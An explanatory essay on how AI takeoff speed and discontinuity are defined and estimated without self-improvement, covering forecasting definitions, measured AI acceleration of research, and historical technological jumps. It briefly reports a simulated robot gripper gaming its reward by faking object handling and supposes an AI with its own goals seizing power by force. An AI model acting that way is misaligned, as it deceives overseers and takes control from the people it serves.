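# AI takeoff speed and discontinuity without self-improvement: how they are defined and estimated

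## What do takeoff and discontinuity mean if AI does not improve itself?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) with limited influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. People who expect such a transition disagree about how long it would last and whether it would include a sudden leap. Much of that disagreement concerns feedback, in which machines able to do AI research could build better machines, which could do the research better still. But takeoff could also be abrupt for other reasons. One last component might turn a mediocre system into a capable one, or there might already be so much computing hardware that a great many copies of the first capable program could run immediately. The study of takeoff without self-improvement deals with those possibilities, and with how long takeoff would last if people did all the research.

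Developers make most of today's AI systems by training them. A computer runs a program containing billions of adjustable numbers on text, images or practice tasks, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes the numbers to improve the results. The amount of arithmetic this takes is the training compute ("compute" alone means computing power in general). More training compute improves these systems, and so do better methods. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, defines algorithmic progress as getting better at turning compute into capabilities.

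Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithmic progress into a single measure called effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. According to AI Futures (2025), the researcher Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 report by converting algorithmic progress into the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before and the algorithms have become three times as efficient, effective compute has risen thirtyfold. Because the numbers get large, people count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thirtyfold increase is about one and a half orders of magnitude, and a 10,000-fold increase is four.

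The level of capability at the center of the debate goes by several names. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), which set out in 2021 to map the disagreements about dangers from advanced AI, uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because many people think that terms such as "artificial general intelligence" carry assumptions about what intelligence is. The project's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines HLMI as machines that can, singly or together, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, or quickly learn to do them. A collection of narrow systems would therefore qualify if together they covered these tasks, and no single machine would have to resemble a human mind.

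### Jumps and feedback

MTAIR distinguishes two questions about the period around HLMI. The first is whether there will be a discontinuity, meaning a very large and very sudden jump in capability, far above what the earlier trend would have predicted. The jump need not be a discontinuity in the mathematical sense; a steep enough rise counts. The second is whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which HLMI speeds up work on its own hardware or software so much that progress becomes almost vertical over a large range. An explosion is driven by self-improvement, or feedback, in which AI speeds up the research or production that makes better AI. Self-improvement once suggested a program rewriting its own code, but it also includes an AI helping engineers design better chips.

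The answers combine into four possible histories, which can be drawn as lines on a chart of capability over time, with HLMI as a horizontal band across the middle. With neither a jump nor an explosion, the line rises through the band at roughly its old pace and does not run away afterwards. With only a jump, it rises steadily, shoots up near the band, and then returns to something like ordinary progress from a much higher level. With only an explosion, the line crosses the band without a visible break, bends upward more and more steeply, and presumably flattens only as it nears some fundamental limit. MTAIR adds that the explosion may come late, after a stretch of slower growth. With both, the line jumps near the band and then accelerates from its new level. Setting self-improvement aside leaves the first two histories, though anything that could cause a jump alone could equally cause one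 that an explosion then follows.

A jump is also different from fast growth. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the difference with world output over the past 10,000 years, which has grown roughly hyperbolically, meaning that each doubling has tended to take less time than the one before. On a scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden, but one accelerating curve fits the whole record, and the essay calls growth along such a curve "continuous, but fast". It reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step either in capability or in the rate at which capability rises. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived in a single advance.

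Whether progress departs from a trend can depend on which quantity is measured. MTAIR gives a deliberately cartoonish example: a larger language model could raise its score on a test of predicting language from 99% to 99.9%, as the trend predicted, and in the process go from writing news articles to running companies. Its economic usefulness would jump enormously even though its test score stayed on trend. For simplicity, MTAIR treats intelligence, capability and usefulness as roughly one quantity, but acknowledges that no such single scale exists.

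### Arriving suddenly and leaping afterwards

Capability could jump to HLMI from something far weaker, for example because a single missing component was holding back an otherwise finished system. It could also jump from HLMI to something far beyond it. According to MTAIR, this second jump could happen if the first HLMI overshoots the human level, or if there is a hardware overhang, meaning there is far more computing hardware than one system needs to run. A single jump could also go from far below HLMI to far beyond it.

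Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, coined the terms "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath" for a similar distinction. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* defines the first as a history of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a sudden jump to extremely capable ones. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* defines the second as extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence after the first highly capable system exists. People use "hard takeoff" for either, and it is often unclear which they mean.

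In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel distinguished the abrupt arrival of roughly human-level AI from a rapid move to something radically smarter. He said classic arguments about AI risk tend to assume a "brain in a box". In this scenario, for years there are only narrow systems, such as self-driving cars or programs that diagnose diseases from images, and they change the world little. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as capable as a person in most respects. He thought people had extensively discussed whether something radically smarter would soon follow, but had usually left the abrupt arrival as an unstated premise. His alternative was a "smooth expansion", in which AI takes over some more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. The first machine able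 to do everything a person can do would then enter a world already full of systems that outperform people at most things.

Garfinkel's categories do not quite match MTAIR's, because Garfinkel sorts events by whether they happen before or after human-like AI, while MTAIR sorts them by cause. Explosive aftermath therefore covers two processes that MTAIR separates. In the interview, Garfinkel mentioned both running the new system on far more computing power and letting it reprogram itself, and only the first belongs to takeoff without self-improvement. Sudden emergence also requires that earlier AI was of little consequence, so a leap from very useful AI to HLMI would count as a jump for MTAIR but not as sudden emergence.

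The methods in use in late 2026 can no longer produce a jump from irrelevance to superintelligence, because their systems already do consequential work, including in AI research, but another method still might. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a future approach to AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and that the resulting takeoff will probably be extremely sharp and local "even without recursive self-improvement". The essay describes this belief as unusual and contrasts it with the AI 2027 scenario, in which researchers and AIs do millions of person-years of work to cross the same gap.

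Garfinkel also pointed out that some arguments from feedback depend on an unstated earlier jump. His interviewer suggested that a leap might come when one AI system has more power to improve AI than all the others combined. Garfinkel replied that if a single system were ever that far ahead, some jump must already have happened. Something other than feedback would have to create the lead, though feedback could then widen it.

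### What human effort alone would do

Feedback began gradually and before HLMI, although MTAIR wrote in 2021 as though it would begin with HLMI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* had anticipated this gradual start, arguing that AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up enormously.

By late 2026, AI's effect on the pace of AI development was large enough to estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a study of internal data at the AI company Anthropic by the evaluation organization METR. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The factor of two is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies'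 models. Outsiders also cannot easily check the attribution to AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even taken at face value, a doubling implies different speedups depending on what is measured. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, traced the figure back through the research process. Effective compute is the product of hardware and software, so if hardware keeps growing at its old rate, any acceleration must come from software. If the two contributed equally to past progress, software progress must triple for total progress to double. Cotra, allowing for uncertainty, uses a factor of two to three. Software progress in turn requires both researchers' labor and computers for experiments. In a simple model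 that gives these similar weight, labor must speed up by the square of the gain in software, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out faster at the higher pace, which raises the present figure to perhaps ten. These estimates depend on the simple model and on METR's uncertain starting number, but they show how one company could have tenfold feedback as measured by its researchers' labor and only twofold as measured by its progress.

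"Takeoff without self-improvement" is a counterfactual in which human effort alone drives progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this precise by imagining two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI to speed up its algorithmic progress and one that is not allowed to. If the project without AI needs five weeks to achieve what the other does in one, AI has multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by five.

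They apply this to the time between an AI that matches the best human coders in AI research and one that matches the best human AI researchers, where both are faster than humans and cheap enough to run in many copies. In April 2025, they estimated a 15% chance that the first AI would already match the best researchers. Otherwise, they expected the step to take around four years with only humans doing the work. Their simulation with AI assistance cut the time to about 0.3 years. The human-only estimate is therefore useful even to people who are sure that feedback will be strong, because forecasters can start from it and work out how much AI would shorten the time.

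The answer depends on what else the counterfactual holds fixed. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's strict version, researchers have a fixed supply of hardware, their number does not grow, and they may not use any AI newer than 2024 to speed up the work. A looser version would forbid only the help from AI and let chip production and hiring continue as before, so progress would be faster. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, instead uses a historical baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI was contributing much to the research. A historical baseline can be observed, but AI need not be the cause of a departure from it, and METR thought that other factors had probably played the larger role in late 2025. For the same reason, an acceleration over the past year or two is poor evidence of a jump in MTAIR's sense until someone has subtracted the share that feedback contributed.

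### Why the answer matters

People get less warning when AI progress is sudden. If progress is gradual, Garfinkel argued, they can extrapolate from trends and have institutions at least partly in place. He compared this to climate change, which governments handle badly but which would be far worse if the climate changed overnight. Gradual progress also lets people notice faults while they are still harmless. He gave the example of a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object. He expected that at least some of the techniques engineers developed for dealing with such behavior in weak systems would also work on strong ones. If capabilities jumped, engineers would have had much less practice.

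The other concern is that a jump could concentrate power. If there is one, MTAIR expects a single project to control HLMI at first, since one will presumably get there before the others. AI Impacts likewise suggests that a single party could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, only if there were a large discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says a gradual takeoff would leave time to test slightly weaker systems and bring governments on board, but has the drawback that the outcome would depend on competition among many states and companies, with no single place from which to steer it.

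## How is the speed of takeoff measured?

Measuring the speed of takeoff requires choosing either a start and end point or some feature of the path, such as how abruptly economic growth accelerates. Definitions differ so much that the same imagined future can be slow by one definition and fast by another.

### From human level to superintelligence

The classic definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It measures the time from when a machine reaches roughly the human level to when one is far beyond the combined intellectual capacity of humanity. As AI Impacts summarizes Bostrom's classes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-week takeoff would fall between fast and moderate, but the vagueness of the start and end points is a bigger problem.

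"Human level" is an awkward point from which to measure takeoff. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Baumann notes that machines have different strengths from people, and became superhuman at chess and Go while still lacking common sense. If this continues, a machine that at least equals people at every intellectual task will vastly surpass them at most, because its weakest ability will have only just reached human level. On this view, human-level AI marks the end of the transition, so Bostrom's measure starts too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra calls both endpoints "slippery". Cotra writes that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two tend to have a milder version in mind, which leaves further to go before superintelligence.

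More recent forecasts use narrower milestones. AI Futures measures the time from an "Automated Coder", which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that is ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) defines takeoff as the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence and beyond. Both measures start around the point where AI takes over AI research, so as ordinarily used they cover a period that feedback dominates. Forecasters can still ask how long people alone would need to get from one such milestone to another, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for the step from the best coders to the best researchers.

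### How much of the work AI could do

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts measuring takeoff earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's work, for example, includes the cognitive tasks of working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020.

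In the phrase "readily automate," "readily" means that adapting the software and the workplace would be profitable, and that organizations could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automating" a task also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI can automate emailing only once it could write more than a billion comparable ones a day.

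Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it paid for labor, so 20% of that work was worth around $10 trillion. The measurement ends when AI could replace all human cognitive output. It covers the climb toward human level, which Davidson considers the more important area of disagreement. It works whether or not AI helps with the research, so Davidson estimates the length of the climb both with and without that help.

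No existing statistic gives the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. In 2023, Davidson inferred that it was less than 1% from estimates that put the AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion. The list of tasks also changes as new ones appear in the economy. Davidson mostly sets aside the cost of running AI, because he estimated that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost only about $10 an hour, but an early system might be far more expensive to run.

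Baumann proposes to measure takeoff as the time autonomous AI systems take to go from contributing, say, 10% of global economic activity to contributing 90%. This measure works whether AI arrives as one powerful system or as thousands of modest ones, but someone has to decide which contributions are AI's. Baumann would leave out ordinary software and count only systems that make their own decisions, and acknowledges that it may be hard to separate the contributions of people and machines that work closely together. Also, if competition drives the price of AI labor down to its running costs, AI's share of spending will understate its share of the work.

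### How abruptly the economy accelerates

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff speed by the growth of world output instead of by milestones in AI. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, there should also be an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The rule does not apply if output never doubles within a year, and some people expect AI to leave the growth rate roughly unchanged.

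Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* restates the rule as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Researchers can test such a rule on earlier transitions using economic historians' estimates of past output. The report also uses a simpler measure, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Growth of 5% is well above the recent 3%, and Davidson expects people to be struggling to keep up at 20%. Years are easier to picture than ratios, but the two growth rates are again somewhat arbitrary.

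"Slow" is a confusing name for the takeoff Christiano describes, because it is slow only in that the final rise to powerful AI is less abrupt. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that if a slow and a fast takeoff reach the same powerful AI on the same date, the slow one has more capable AI at every moment before then. A slow takeoff could still transform the world within a decade.

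MTAIR's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* instead defines takeoff speed as how fast the world economy grows once HLMI has matured as a technology. MTAIR assumes that without an intelligence explosion, growth settles into a new, faster exponential, which a single doubling time can describe. With an explosion, doubling times keep shrinking, so a single figure isn't enough. The definition therefore suits takeoff without self-improvement especially well. For example, MTAIR describes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, without a discontinuity or an intelligence explosion. The measure omits how long the transition takes, so two worlds with the same final doubling time count as equally fast even if one took five years to get there and the other took fifty.

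### A smooth path that counts as fast

Christiano's rule can classify a takeoff as fast even when nothing jumps. To see this, divide world output into an AI part, *a*, which multiplies by a constant factor *g* every year, and a remainder, *r*, which stays the same. Over one year, output goes from *a* + *r* to *ga* + *r*. It exactly doubles if

*ga* + *r* = 2(*a* + *r*), and therefore *a* = *r*/(*g* − 2).

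Growth gets faster as the AI part gets bigger, so this is when the first one-year doubling begins. (If *g* is 2 or less, there never is one.) Four years earlier the AI part was *a*/*g*⁴. For a four-year doubling to be complete by the time the one-year doubling begins, output must satisfy

*a* + *r* ≥ 2(*a*/*g*⁴ + *r*).

Substituting the value of *a* reduces this to 3 − *g* ≥ 2/*g*⁴. The right-hand side is tiny when *g* is near 3, so takeoff is slow unless the AI sector grows by a factor of more than about 2.97 a year.

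With the remainder set at 100, the two cases look like this:

| Time | Total output, *g* = 2.5 | Total output, *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before the one-year doubling begins | 105 | 100.2 |
| 3 years before | 113 | 100.8 |
| 2 years before | 132 | 103 |
| 1 year before | 180 | 112.5 |
| One-year doubling begins | 300 | 150 |
| One-year doubling ends | 600 | 300 |

At *g* = 2.5, output almost triples in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow. At *g* = 4, output rises by only half over the same period, so takeoff is fast, even though the AI part of the economy quadruples every year with no break in the trend. AI is too small a part of the economy for its growth to matter much until near the end. Two years before the doubling begins, the economy's latest annual growth rate is a little over 2%.

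If the remainder grows by 3% a year, the dividing line moves only to about 3.2, but the ratio of doubling times becomes very sensitive to *g*. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling takes about a year and a half at *g* = 2.5 and about ten years at *g* = 4.

The other definitions separate these two economies much less. For AI's share of output to rise from 10% to 90%, the AI part must grow from a ninth of the rest of the economy to nine times the rest, a factor of 81. If the rest stays constant, that takes 4.8 years at *g* = 2.5 and 3.2 years at *g* = 4, so by Baumann's measure the fast takeoff is only about a year and a half shorter than the slow one. Baumann also suggests counting in "economic time", in which one doubling of output equals 20 years, roughly what it takes today. Total output grows ninefold in both cases, so both last about 63 years of economic time. The two takeoffs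 change the size of the economy equally, but the difference between them may still matter to someone who has to get a law passed. Baumann also offers "political time", which is adjusted for the rate of social change. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful work people can do during it on making AI safe. If better tools made every computer scientist a hundred times as effective, a few days might be enough for that work.

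Christiano's rule depends on *g* in the last few years before AI's output rivals everything else, when *a* is in the trillions. AI Futures put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth rate held until *a* reached the trillions, and if revenue were a good measure of AI's output, takeoff would be fast. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year by then, takeoff would be slow. AI Futures notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off.

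The example also assumes that the two parts simply add, as if AI and people worked in separate economies. If AI makes people's own work more productive, output starts rising earlier, while the AI part is still small, which favors a slow takeoff. Shortages of things that AI cannot supply would also make the acceleration gentler, by holding *g* down as AI's output grew.

### Is world output the right thing to measure?

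In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues against using gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, to measure takeoff speed. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return matters most for AI risk. By that point, people have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays, so there is no particular reason for them to coincide. For example, a system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought might be too expensive to do much for the economy but still clever enough to outmaneuver its opponents.

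Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth in 1700 was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because growth first seemed to be taking off then, and that the point of no return had already passed. This is a weaker claim than that output gave no sign at all, but it still counts against using output as an alarm. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the features people want from one, including warning signs, awareness of the risks and several competing powers, though he concedes that nobody could settle a bet with such a definition.

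The way statisticians compare output between years could also hide a great deal of progress. They correct for changes in the price of a basket of goods. Suppose that things AI can produce make up half the cost of a fixed basket. If they become ten times cheaper and other prices stay the same, the basket costs 55% of what it did. If they become ten thousand times cheaper, it still costs just over 50%. Output corrected in this way would barely differ between the two cases.

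World output still has advantages as a measure. Governments already measure it, and it covers the whole economy, whereas a test of AI covers only the tasks its designers thought of. Davidson adds that output is correlated with military power and technological progress. He also expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI, so if it accelerated with no other apparent cause, AI would be the likely explanation. Christiano was not persuaded by Kokotajlo's argument when the two discussed it. He expects AI products to have development cycles short enough for companies to use each generation, and speed up the economy, before a substantially better one exists.

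Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for takeoff in 12 economic indicators, including output growth, productivity, interest rates and electricity generation. It compares each indicator with a range of values simulated from its history before 2020, and counts a reading in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence of takeoff. The lab finds no decisive evidence so far, and output growth remains around its historical average. The share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of software and research in business assets both reach the 5% threshold, but they were already rising before 2020, so they provide little evidence about recent AI. Normal output growth does not rule out that a takeoff in AI's abilities is already well under way.

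Much of this dispute is about two different things, which Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* calls the takeoff of capabilities and the takeoff of impact. The first is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass the human level. The second is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. A fast takeoff of capabilities makes a fast takeoff of impact more likely, but regulation, caution and equipment shortages could spread the impact over decades. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. Impact can also take off faster than capabilities. In an extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a system with goals of its own suddenly takes power by force.

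Davidson thinks that impact is probably more important than capabilities, but that capabilities are easier to forecast. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra prefers a measure of impact that doesn't use GDP. It is based on the average pace of progress over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. People who expect a fast takeoff think that centuries' worth of progress could eventually happen within months or even days, while skeptics expect a modest speedup at most. The size of the speedup directly affects whether a country with a six-month lead in AI would have an overwhelming lead in weapons. But using this measure requires deciding what counts as a year of progress in a field such as batteries,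 and it applies only after AI can already do the scientists' intellectual work.

The five main definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Start point | End point | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: time from human level to superintelligence | AI at roughly the human level | AI far beyond humanity's combined intellect | Tests of general ability, up to far above the human level | AI may never be "human-level" in any clear sense |
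| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | None; the rule compares the order of two doublings | First one-year doubling of world output | World output, year by year | Decisive events may come before growth does |
| Davidson: share of cognitive tasks AI could automate | 20% | 100% | What AI could do, task by task, weighted by 2020 earnings | Nobody can measure the share directly |
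| Baumann: share of economic activity due to autonomous AI | For example, 10% | For example, 90% | Output, divided between AI and everything else | Hard to separate AI's contribution from people's |
| MTAIR: economic doubling time after HLMI | HLMI has matured | None; it is a growth rate | World output after the transition | Omits how long the transition took |

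## How is a jump measured, and how often have technologies made one?

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It spent several years collecting technologies that might have made such a jump, to get a starting estimate of how often jumps happen before considering anything specific to AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Human effort drove progress in all of them, so they are a natural comparison for takeoff without self-improvement.

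### Converting a surprise into years

The researchers first chose what to measure, which is harder than choosing a technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight measures that a new cotton gin (a machine that removes the seeds from cotton) might improve, including the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries. A new gin could produce a jump in one of these and not in the others. The researchers mostly used measures they could find data for, and they excluded any that someone could construct just to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street.

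Next they estimate how fast the measure was improving before the advance. They assume it grew by the same amount each year (linear progress) or by the same percentage (exponential progress), unless the data very clearly follow another pattern. They judge by eye how far back the current trend goes, and need at least two earlier data points to call it a trend.

AI Impacts then converts the advance into years. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, it counts no jump when a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives at once.

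For a measure that goes from *x*₀ to *x*₁ in *t* years, the size of the jump is

(*x*₁ − *x*₀)/*r* − *t* if the old trend was linear, rising by *r* a year, and

ln(*x*₁/*x*₀)/ln(1 + *g*) − *t* if it was exponential, rising by a fraction *g* a year.

In the example, 2 units a year is a third of a percent of 600. If the total had instead grown by that percentage each year, reaching 800 would have taken 86 years, and the jump would be 81 years instead of 95.

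AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The size of a jump depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the new machine. If progress had been 40 units a year, the same machine would have arrived on time. A fairly modest improvement can therefore count as an enormous jump in a field that hardly anyone was trying to advance.

A jump of many years also isn't necessarily surprising. Suppose yearly progress in the example typically strays from its average by 2 units. Random variation grows with the square root of time, so over five years it comes to about 4.5 units, and a machine 190 units ahead of schedule is extremely surprising. If yearly progress typically strays by 50 units, the five-year variation is about 112 units, and the same 95-year jump is much less surprising. AI Impacts handles this by having a researcher judge whether each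 jump clearly departed from an established trend, and it calls the ones that did "robust".

### Jumps that depend on the curve

Changing the assumed shape of the trend can make jumps disappear. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) tracks the Royal Navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. If the trend is assumed to be linear at first and exponential later, the ships' tonnage jumped at least ten years ahead of it eleven times, and their weight did so six times. The largest jump came in 1860 with HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armored warships with iron hulls. It raised the tonnage record from 4,116 to 6,039, which put it 77 years ahead of the trend.

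The tonnage data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply toward a fixed date:

tonnage = (1/(*c* × year + *d*))^(1/3), where *c* and *d* are constants.

If this is right, 1/tonnage³ should fall in a straight line, and it roughly does. The line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinitely large ship. *Warrior* was only nine years ahead of this curve, and no warship was more than ten years ahead.

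That result is partly automatic. The hyperbola reaches infinite size in 1869, so a ship launched before then can't be further ahead of the curve than the number of years left until 1869. The SS *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship launched in 1858, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, the maximum possible for a ship launched that year. A curve that removes every past jump may still predict future progress poorly. The hyperbola soon failed, because nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899.

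The number of jumps in land speed records also depends on how the trend is fitted. The records contain no jump of more than ten years if treated as a single linear trend, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years if treated as several shorter trends.

### The first of its kind

The method doesn't work for the first of anything. When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one. That number had never risen before, so at the previous rate the increase represented infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts sets such cases aside because every measure that begins at zero has such a jump, and most are uninteresting.

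Requiring a past trend might seem to exclude HLMI, the event that matters most here. HLMI would be the first of its kind and could start high on some important measure, as the first airplane started out 40 feet wide without anyone having built up to that width. AI Impacts replies that people have usually been pursuing important things already by other means, so a broader measure with a past trend exists. For instance, an AI that could revolutionize the economy would also jump on a measure such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This answer holds as long as researchers look at the broader measures, which AI Impacts concedes it may have systematically failed to do.

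### What the search found

Of the 38 trends, 20 contain at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 contain a large, robust jump. One event can produce jumps in several related trends, and ten events account for all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
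| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second working transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic (passenger speed also jumped) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
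| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looked for the cause of each jump. Some seem to reflect a change in what people wanted to build more than a new ability to build it. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, fired 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and wore out its barrels quickly. It may have been feasible for some time but not worth building until an army wanted to frighten a city. The steamship *Great Eastern*, another of the jumps, never filled its holds and lost money for years.

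In other cases, a jump came when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, but early airplanes flew just hundreds of feet. By 1919, an airplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping, and 16 years of improvement in speed entered the record for Atlantic crossings at once. The first plane to make the crossing averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

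Missiles are a more extreme case, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and must travel at something like 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first one to do so was bound to be much faster than airplanes. Grace points out that although this jump broke the trend in delivery speed, someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted it.

### Nuclear weapons

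Over about a thousand years, the energy explosives released per kilogram rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much as TNT. At the earlier rate of a fourfold gain per thousand years, going from 2 to 4,500 times would have taken between five and six thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits the earlier trend slightly differently and estimates about 7,000 years. Other plausible curves still give a jump of over 3,000 years, so the choice of curve hardly matters in this case.

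Early nuclear weapons improved explosive energy per weight by thousands of times, but they evidently did not bring a comparable improvement in energy per dollar. An early bomb cost about $335 million to produce, in 2014 dollars, and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 per ton. In 1920, a ton of actual TNT cost about $10,500, and ammonium nitrate with the same energy cost about $5,600. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the bombs, over the nine built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. These comparisons are rough, because the price of an early bomb comes from an anecdote and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts also has no long series of earlier prices, so it can't measure a jump in cost-effectiveness or rule out a modest one.

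AI Impacts thinks the size of the jump nuclear weapons made has more to do with the enormous gap between the energies of nuclear and chemical reactions than with the chain reaction, which people often cite because it needs a critical mass of material and so creates a threshold. The late discovery also mattered. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think the bombs were possible a few years before they existed, so nobody had considered the investment and rejected it. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that the bombs were already worth building when people discovered them. Had physicists understood the possibility much earlier, governments might have waited for costs to fall until a bomb was only just worth its price.

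### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took over a week. The first working cable was much faster. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to transmit, and President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. The signals were weak, and operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer tried a higher voltage, which blew out the cable's insulation after 400 messages. Reliable service began with another cable in July 1866.

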